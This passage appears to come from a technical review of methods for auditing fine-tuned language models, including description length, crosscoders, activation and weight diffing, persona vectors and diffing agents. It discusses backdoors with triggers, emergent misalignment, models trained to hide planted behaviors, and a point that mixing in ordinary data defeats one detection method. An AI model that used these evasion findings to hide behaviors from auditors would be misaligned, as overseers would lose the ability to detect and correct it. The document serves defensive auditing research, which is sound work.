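The instruction "Decline every request." has 22 characters, or 176 bits in plain text, and it reverses the response to almost every ordinary prompt if the model follows instructions reliably. An instruction to stop refusing would be about as short, although a model with good safety training might not obey it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusal, so their half-kilobyte program for mathematics is only indirect evidence that reversing a model's refusal behavior takes few bits.

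Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only ten safety examples restored refusals in models that had lost them. If each example is 500 characters long, the set takes up 5 KB before compression. A program containing those examples and a training script completely describes the change. About 40 safe examples removed most of the emergent misalignment in the models that Rao and colleagues trained.

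One possible reason that so little information suffices is that the base model can already produce both kinds of response, so a description of the change only has to select between them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training may only need to steer the first few tokens toward a refusal, because the model then tends to continue the way it began.

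By contrast, harmless facts can take many bits to describe. A directory of 100,000 random ten-digit phone numbers needs about 3.3 million bits, nearly 19,000 times as many as the instruction to decline every request. An auditor who ranked fine-tunes by description length would put one that taught a model the directory far above one that made it decline every request.

Description length counts behavior that is too rare to noticeably affect an average KL. If a backdoor responds only to a trigger of 16 random letters, specifying the trigger takes about 75 bits, even if nobody ever types it. But a useful fine-tune can require millions of bits, so 75 more would be hard to notice, and the total doesn't show which bits belong to the backdoor.

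### Compression and resistance to alignment

Researchers have also used compression to study whether models resist alignment. In this work, "compression" usually refers to how well a model compresses text, which is equivalent to how well it predicts the text, rather than to the size of an update. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (June 2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argued that language models are "elastic" and tend to return to their pretrained behavior. They treated a model as a compressor for a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. Under their assumptions, adding a little new data worsens compression of each dataset in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast.

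The test for resistance used checkpoints saved while fine-tuning three Llama models. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers. The difference was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to learn.

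In the rebound test, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The experiments are a useful record, but they don't establish that the compression theory explains the results. The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas fine-tuning normally comes after pretraining and doesn't reuse its data. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples,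 and suggests that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions pull it back the most.

More recently, Huang, Chen and Dong trained base models toward safe or misaligned behavior and then in the opposite direction (*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, May 2026). Misaligned models also returned quickly to their earlier behavior when trained on benign answers, which shows that rebound is not specific to alignment. Models trained on refusals that all followed one template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training data was unrelated to safety. A general pull toward pretraining doesn't by itself explain that difference.

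Huang and colleagues then trained the models in the original direction again, starting from checkpoints whose behavior scores were close to those before any of this training. Models with more of the initial training relearned the behavior faster, and this held for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews. Two models can therefore score the same on a behavioral test but need different amounts of training to bring a disposition back. Huang and colleagues counted training steps, not bits, and their theory assumes a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning.

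Description length could measure this hidden difference. If the scoring rule gives one point for each harmful request that a model answers, C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that makes the model comply at a given rate. An auditor could search for short programs that do this to the base model and to the fine-tuned model. A much shorter program for the fine-tuned model would be a warning sign, but one could exist even if the search didn't find it.

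### Measuring the rate of a disposition

The main experiments on description length measured gains in mathematics, translation, instruction following and similar tasks. David and colleagues included a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but they measured how well the model predicted the answers, not how its behavior changed. A test on values would need a separate retention score for each behavior *b*:

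Retain_b(r) = (rate_b with the compressed update − rate_b of the base) / (rate_b with the full update − rate_b of the base)

If fine-tuning raises the rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 60%, a compressed update that raises it to 58% keeps 90% of the change. The same compressed update might keep only half of a change in flattery. Measuring each disposition separately could show whether some changes need more precision than others.

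The score is unstable when fine-tuning has barely changed a behavior, because the denominator is close to zero. Even in the deception example, with 1,000 independent answers from each model, the 90% figure would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Researchers would also have to check that compression hadn't made the model incoherent.

A matched control, fine-tuned on harmless data with the same format and subject matter, would show how many bits the harmful content adds. Researchers would need to compress both updates with the same methods, put equal effort into finding a short description of each, and repeat the comparison on several base models. They would also need to test prompts that contain any known triggers, because compression could remove a backdoor while keeping 90% of the update's effect on ordinary prompts.

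## Model diffing: which internal features and directions changed

In model diffing, researchers compare the internals or outputs of the base and fine-tuned models, find what differs, and then try to work out how the differences affect the model's behavior. This can reveal changes in dispositions that no one thought to test, which measuring each disposition separately would miss.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

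An 8-billion-parameter Llama model computes 4,096 numbers, called activations, at every layer for each token it reads. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across all the activations, and that a layer's activations are roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. They call these directions features. A layer can hold far more features than it has activations because only a few features are active at a time.

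A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features. Its encoder turns an activation list *x* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction while keeping few strengths above zero. For a question about explosives, the result might be 5 times one direction plus 2 times another, plus a small error. The set of directions is called a dictionary. It comes without labels, so researchers or another language model label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. They can test the label by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and checking whether the model's answers change as expected.

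### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text, computes one shared list of strengths, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate decoder:

z = sparse( ½ (E_base·x_base + E_ft·x_ft) )

x_base ≈ D_base·z  and  x_ft ≈ D_ft·z

Every feature therefore has two directions, one for each model. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

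R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

If the lengths are 0.9 and 1.1, R is 0.45 and both models use the feature. If they are 0.1 and 1.9, R is 0.05, which suggests that fine-tuning created or greatly strengthened the feature.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) repeats the company's usual analogy for model diffing. Programmers review a new version of their software by reading the "diff", a list of changed lines, instead of rereading everything. Model diffing is meant to let researchers do the same with models, including for changes that no existing test covers. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used model diffing to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated developed during training.

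Unlike a software diff, a crosscoder's comparison is inexact. Training rewards a crosscoder for reconstructing both models, and a shared feature helps with both at once. On artificial data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned concepts belonging to only one model later than shared ones. They also trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 features that leaned most toward Llama, the average ratio was 0.89, so Qwen's version of the direction was still about an eighth as long as Llama's.

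Early crosscoders could also make shared features look exclusive to one model. They kept features sparse with an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each feature's contribution. To reduce this penalty, training can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the model that uses it less. Training can also split one shared concept into two features, one per model. Julian Minder and colleagues described both artifacts in 2025. Newer designs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths in each batch of text and sets the others to zero.

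Jiralerspong and Bricken's design reserves part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama with Qwen, a feature reserved for Llama had no direction in Qwen, so training couldn't turn it into a shared one. With 5% of the dictionary reserved, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature for refusing on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about. When they strengthened this feature, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

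The researchers present the method as a first screen because most of the features it marked as exclusive did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. Results also varied across five runs with different random seeds or reserved shares. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, in only two or three. A bigger drawback for auditing fine-tunes is that the design worked poorly in preliminary trials when one model was a fine-tune of the other, which the researchers leave to future work to explain.

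### Finding a small change among large similarities

Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for a crosscoder. If training has changed a model only slightly, and mostly on a few kinds of text, a feature for that change barely reduces the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder spends its limited number of active features on other things. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = x_ft − x_base:

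L_Δ = ‖ Δ − (D_ft − D_base)·z_Δ ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the strengths of features set aside for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The shared features help reconstruct each model but can't be used to explain the difference. The training text also makes differences easier to find. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the answers.

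The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, models trained to have a known unusual behavior. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some showed emergent misalignment, one hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers steered with the three features that had the most extreme ratios, and at least one was relevant in all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper is inconsistent about one of the two settings).

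In models with emergent misalignment, adjusting one feature raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and adding it to the base model made that model misaligned too. Strengthening a second feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. So training on bad advice had changed at least two separable dispositions, which a single distance or divergence measure would have combined.

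Kassem and colleagues also tested whether the method reports differences where none exist by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every ratio for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations, so Δ is zero. A harder test would be to compare a harmful fine-tune with a matched control and check whether the harmless update also produces extreme features.

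A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on Δ. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this kind of difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then used 2,500 test prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, to find the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the others, as measured by a score that combines precision, recall and the false-alarm rate.

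At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, even though the scale runs to 1, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, which was 125 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 but recall is 125/500, or 0.25, so the combined score is 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

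The crosscoder in this comparison used the older L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap. The study covers only one backdoor in one very small model. Kumar also used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of as many as 30,720 features. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels, so the result shows that the backdoor left a clean signal but doesn't show that such an auditor could have found it.

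### Traces on unrelated text

Some fine-tunes are easy to diff without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they averaged the activation difference across samples for each of the first five token positions. This gave them five directions for each fine-tune without using its fine-tuning data.

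They interpreted each direction by converting it into tokens and by steering the fine-tuned model with it. To get the tokens, they either passed the direction through the model's last layer or inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name what the direction represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered model responded to an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Across the model organisms, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training topic.

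To test whether this information helps an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked what each of 33 model organisms had been trained to do. The organisms were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six played the secret-word game and one expressed a love of cats. A separate model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and 4 or 5 required specific details.

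| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is fair in that every prompt went to both the base and fine-tuned models, so the black-box agent could compare their answers too. Its disadvantage was that it could not see the activations.

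Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related words slightly more likely, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on web text fell in two of them, as expected if the traces are overfitting, but the result for the third was unclear because its activations had shifted so much overall.

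Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces of fine-tuning. The researchers added up to 80,000 web pages to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 pages made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed, but this effect was much smaller in the two other models. Someone who wanted to hide the purpose of a fine-tune from this method could probably do so with little effort.

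Fine-tuning a general assistant resembles the mixed data far more than 40,000 documents on one topic, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they examined ordinary chat training. In another test, they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model from before chat training. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference now included all the chat training, so the narrow training had left a much stronger trace than the chat training. The 91% success rate therefore applies to a kind of fine-tune that is unusually easy to detect. The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, which came from the same four families of model organisms.

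### Reading the directions of the update

The singular vectors of ΔW are another set of directions to interpret, and finding them requires no text. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan use the two matrices in each layer that write the attention and feed-forward results back into the activations. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's update, or 40 per layer. To learn what a direction does, they run a million conversations through the model, collect the ten most aligned with it and the ten least aligned, and have GPT-5.1 summarize them in at most ten words.

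Zhong and Raghunathan applied this method to three released assistants and produced some findings that could be checked. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Given 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. They also found directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and confirmed that OLMo's fine-tuning data contained such material.

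Other topics left no visible direction. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no summary mentioned it. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behavior. Alternatively, the method may have missed a change spread over many weak directions.

When Zhong and Raghunathan used the same directions to flag unusual inputs, they caught at least 93% of triggered responses in eight of nine backdoor setups, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth they caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. This method detects a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, which may never happen in an audit before release.

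*AuditBench* is a harder test for finding an unknown behavior. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Each model learned its behavior from either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, and was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write many text openings for the target to continue. None of the tools that read activations compared the model with its base.

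A 2026 workshop paper at ICML, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adds that comparison. Its first method replaces each weight difference with its single strongest piece:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …  becomes  σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor adds this reduced update to the base model and asks the resulting model about its quirks. The idea is that the strongest piece of the update encodes the planted behavior and the weaker pieces encode the training not to confess it. According to the abstract, the method does much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stays close to the baseline on models trained on conversations.

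A forum post, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, reports that the same method on the same benchmark had success rates of 85% to 98% for document-trained models and 18% to 38% for conversation-trained ones. The gain over *AuditBench*'s own tools is smaller than it looks, because their best tool had already reached 87% and 83% on the two sets of document-trained models. It did so without access to the base model and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, whereas the post's investigator was GPT-5.

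*AuditBench* may also suit this method unusually well. It trained the behavior and the refusal to confess as two separate LoRA adapters and then added them together, so they may be easier to separate than after a single training run. The post also describes a trial on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models. The strongest piece alone revealed none of them, and the two or three strongest revealed three. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on preference training, the strongest directions also did not reproduce the full adapter's behavior.

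The ICML paper's second method needs only the models' outputs. It amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's. Suppose fine-tuning raises a revealing token's logit by 3, but its logit is still 5 below the top token's, which hasn't changed. Normal sampling would choose the revealing token less than 1% of the time. Adding twice the difference raises its logit by another 6, making it the top token. The paper reports that this method matches the weight-based one. It also works without the base model, with a reference model that is given a safety prompt.

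### Activations and weights can disagree

A direction that matters for behavior may barely show up in the update. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the kind of speaker the model had been told to expect. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions, a "persona subspace", before any harmful training. The subspaces for four unrelated topics overlapped heavily.

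Nadaf then tried removing the subspace at different points by projecting it out, which means subtracting the part of an activation or gradient that lies in it. All rates below are shares of answers judged misaligned.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Project it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention; 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Project it out of the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no projection |
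| Project it out of a misaligned model's activations while it answers | Rate falls by 36% | Rate rises by 1.6% with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |

In the first row, the model never became misaligned because it trained without access to the subspace. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model left almost two-thirds of the misalignment in place. The behavior may also depend on directions outside the subspace, or removing the subspace after training may be less effective than blocking it during training.

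The contrast between activations and weights in the first two rows is striking, but the runs also differed in how the model was trained. Nadaf trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix in the activation runs and only two in the weight runs, so each has its own baseline. The activation projection also eliminated the narrow behavior, reducing the model's score for giving bad advice in its training domain from 0.902 to zero. Under the weight projection, the score was 0.819. The model with projected activations may have lost the ability to learn any kind of bad character, although this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result and isn't independent evidence. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have carried less of the model's activity. All these results come from one model.

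One possible reason for the contrast is that a layer's output can change in two ways. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W by ΔW and its input a by δ, the output changes by ΔW·(a + δ) + W·δ. Stopping ΔW from writing into the subspace removes only the first term's contribution there. The second term can still move the output along the same directions, because the original weights W act on the changed input.

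Nadaf also edited three published misaligned models, subtracting the part of the update that wrote directly into the persona subspace. That part made up only 0.3% of the update's squared length, and removing it did not selectively reduce the models' broad misalignment. An auditor who searched ΔW for a known misalignment direction could therefore find almost nothing, even in a clearly misaligned model.

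### Can diffing measure the size of a change?

Jiralerspong and Bricken say they aim to find specific differences between models, and they contrast this with work that measures the distance between models. But diffing also produces numbers that might measure how much a model changed, and some are better candidates than others.

Counting changed features is the least promising approach. In one crosscoder design, the researcher sets the number of features exclusive to each model. In a standard crosscoder, the number depends on the cutoff for R and on the size of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Counting directions in the update has a similar problem. For example, Llama had twice as many emoji directions as OLMo but used emojis less than a quarter as often.

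The length of the average activation shift doesn't depend on a dictionary, but it does depend on the layer and on how the model encodes its function. In Kumar's small model, the difference between base and fine-tuned activations accounted for 0.6% of the variance at layer 14 and 5.3% at layer 26 under LoRA. Rotating all of a Llama-style model's activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged. If the rotation turns every activation vector by 90 degrees, each vector's shift is 1.4 times as long as the vector, although no disposition has changed.

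The length of the shift has been an inconsistent measure. Zhong and Raghunathan used it as a baseline for detecting triggers in five backdoored models. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it detected 97% of triggered prompts in one model and 12% in another, while their singular-vector method detected at least 98% in all five. In *RL's Razor*, activation change was also a mediocre predictor of forgetting.

Movement along a trait direction comes closest to measuring a change of disposition. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these directions, which they call persona vectors, in 2025. To build one for flattery, a researcher prompts a model to flatter and then to do the opposite, keeps the responses that a judge confirms, and subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The movement caused by fine-tuning is then the part of the average activation shift that lies along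 this vector *v*:

movement = (average x_ft − average x_base) · v / ‖v‖

A shift of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 to the flattery vector moves the model 1 unit toward flattery. A shift of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 moves it 1.8 units, even though the overall change is smaller. Repeating this calculation for several traits gives a profile, like the one EMERGE gives for behavior.

A profile of this kind needs vectors that keep their meaning after fine-tuning, and encouraging evidence suggests that they do. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, flattering, impolite and humorous behavior from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant toward the same traits,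 even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. An auditor could therefore extract vectors from a trusted base model and use them to measure models fine-tuned from it.

Moving activations equally far doesn't produce equal changes in behavior. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered models from different stages of post-training, scaling each push to the model's typical activation length, the push toward evil had a weaker effect after preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning. The response isn't proportional within one model either. As Nadaf added more of the persona subspace to the original model, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. With even larger amounts, the measured rate fell because the answers became incoherent.

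A researcher could calibrate the scale by plotting movement against behavior for reference fine-tunes of the same base model. The measurement would still cover only the traits that have a vector and the prompts used to compute the averages. A shift that appears only after a trigger would not show up in the average over ordinary text, and the same is true of KL divergence.

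## Describing the difference in words

A distance or divergence, such as a forward KL of 0.07 nats, doesn't show the auditor what changed. Some methods instead produce a statement, for example "the fine-tuned model flatters users more when they share their own writing". The auditor can compare that statement with the supplier's instructions, decide whether it matters and write prompts to test it.

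The statement may also be false, because a language model usually writes it after reading a limited number of answers. It becomes a measurement when someone checks how often it holds on new prompts. Suppose the statement is that the fine-tuned model flatters more, and a judge compares the two models' answers to 500 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The judge sees a difference in flattery in 60 pairs, and the fine-tuned model flatters more in 51 of them. The statement then applies to 12% of the prompts and is correct for 85% of those.

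### From a sentence to a rate

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) used this kind of test to compare two ways of generating such statements, or hypotheses. Both methods need only the models' answers. In the simpler one, both models answered the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar descriptions, and Gemini condensed each group into one hypothesis. The researchers dropped any group in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions attributed the behavior to the same model.

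Gemini also acted as the judge. For each hypothesis and each pair of answers, it chose the answer that fit better, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. It did this first on the original 1,000 pairs, to remove hypotheses that their own data contradicted, and then on 500 held-out prompts. Two numbers describe the result:

frequency = pairs where the judge picks either answer / all pairs

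accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the predicted model / pairs where it picks either answer

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a net difference, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model has a net difference of 10 percentage points. So does one that appears in every pair and points to the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report the two separately.

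One of their test models was Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The table gives four of the hypotheses about it, with the net difference calculated from the other two columns. The "autoencoder" rows come from the second method, described below.

| The fine-tuned model… | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives shorter answers | Simple | 94.2% | 82.6% | 73.0 |
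| makes up facts | Simple | 71.3% | 39.1% | 16.7 |
| gives potentially harmful advice as an overconfident, simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 16.0 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Simple | 100% | 3.4% | 3.4 |

The most alarming hypothesis has the smallest net difference, so an auditor shouldn't rank findings by that number. A frequency of 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 pairs, and even with no errors among them, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends down to about 80%. The two hypotheses about harmful advice describe much the same behavior, yet their frequencies differ by a factor of five, so the frequency depends on the wording of the hypothesis as well as on the model.

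The autoencoder method passes each prompt and answer through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder attached. It selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers, and Gemini turns those into hypotheses. This method and the simple method were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder's hypotheses described more superficial details of the text. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simple method found that the newer one "uses tables", while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

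Both methods missed the planted behavior in a Gemma 2 9B model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to elicit it. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. The assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them, and a search through almost 20,000 prompts gave the same result. The judge was unreliable here too, counting the phrase "especially for women" in packing advice as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

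A second problem is that a method that proposes many hypotheses will find some that fit by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues address this with a significance test in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They sort prompts by topic and have a language model propose one difference per topic, typically after reading 20 pairs of answers. A second language model then reads single answers to held-out prompts, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each matches the description of one model or the other. With 135 topics and a 5% error rate per test, about seven hypotheses would pass even if the models were identical, so the researchers apply a correction that limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted to 5%.

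The procedure was tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was secretly instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for every persona, at least one accepted hypothesis named the persona, even though the prompts that produced it were about something else. On average, 34.6 of 35 topics produced an accepted hypothesis, but only 65% of topics produced one that named the persona. The other accepted hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits. Passing a blind test shows that a description distinguishes two models, but a better description may still exist.

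The number of accepted hypotheses is an unreliable measure of how much a model changed, because it depends heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues accepted 108 of 135 hypotheses for a Llama model trained on a reasoning model's answers, and 41 of 135 for a much narrower change, an edit to a model's stored knowledge. But on prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, they accepted about 37 of 50 for the knowledge edit.

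### Agents that write their own prompts

In an informal 2026 research update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to avoid the limits of a fixed prompt set by using a "diffing agent", a language model that questions two other models and looks for differences. The agent starts from a seed prompt, has at most ten turns, and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, try to refute its own hypotheses, and report "no difference found" if none survives.

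Across 50 runs per pair of models, the agent found some differences that few people would have thought to test for. Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often called them "Elias Thorne".

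The team measured false reports by giving the agent two identical models. This test is harder for an agent than for a crosscoder, because identical models still give different sampled answers. Google DeepMind describes the false-positive rate as low and expects it to fall further if separate agents propose and check the hypotheses. The agent's instructions mention a 5% significance level, but that offers limited protection when the agent considers many patterns. If it tested 20 independent patterns at that level on identical models, it would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

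In another test, one of the models followed a hidden rule, such as replying in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. A separate model checked each prompt and added the instruction only if the trigger was present. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behavior and half for the trigger, with partial credit for a version that was too narrow. It was much better at finding behaviors than triggers. In one case, the model changed how it indented Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change but reported that it happened whenever the model wrote Python.

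An agent with access to only one model almost always did worse on subtle rules. In the indentation case, it reported that the model called all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby". Without the other model for comparison, it couldn't tell whether a habit was new.

The diffing agent also failed to find the assumption about the user's gender in the Gemma model. Instead, it reported that the fine-tuned model gave short, unformatted answers and no longer identified itself as an AI or explained its limits in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the test model's conspicuous side effects. This is a fair criticism of the test, but a supplier's model may also have conspicuous side effects, which could distract an agent from something worse. Still, the missing disclaimer is itself a change of disposition, and a search for only the planted behavior would have missed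 it.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Asking a fine-tuned model what it learned rarely works. Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT, trains an adapter to make such answers accurate. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced it in these steps:

1. They chose 4,760 topics and gave each a secret trigger, a code beginning with three particular digits at the start of the user's message.
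2. For each topic, they generated training answers that brought up the topic when the trigger was present. A model with basketball as its topic, for example, compared language models to star players when the message contained the right code, and otherwise answered normally.
3. They trained a separate rank-1 LoRA adapter for each topic, which gave them 4,760 updates with known labels.
4. They combined the base model with each of 4,660 updates and one additional adapter of rank 16. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" and trained only the additional adapter, so that the combined model would give the right topic.
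5. They applied the finished adapter to the other 100 updates and asked the same question.

If M is the base model, Δᵢ a labeled update, q the question and yᵢ the correct description, training chooses the adapter A that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, M + Δᵢ + A)

Because the adapter stays the same while the updates vary, it has to make the combined model's answer depend on the update instead of memorizing one answer.

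A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, DIT scored 4.76 although the question didn't contain the trigger. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and having another language model guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT did about as well as a guesser that saw 20 answers to prompts containing the trigger. DIT still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character that the training updates had never used. It also worked on higher-rank adapters and on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

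Goel and colleagues also report two serious limits. First, an adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarizing updates trained on news stories. An adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics. Second, the method failed to recover triggers. An adapter trained to report the three-digit code got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behavior, though they call this partly speculation. For example, someone reading a password program can see that it will print "yes" for the right password without being able to work out the password.

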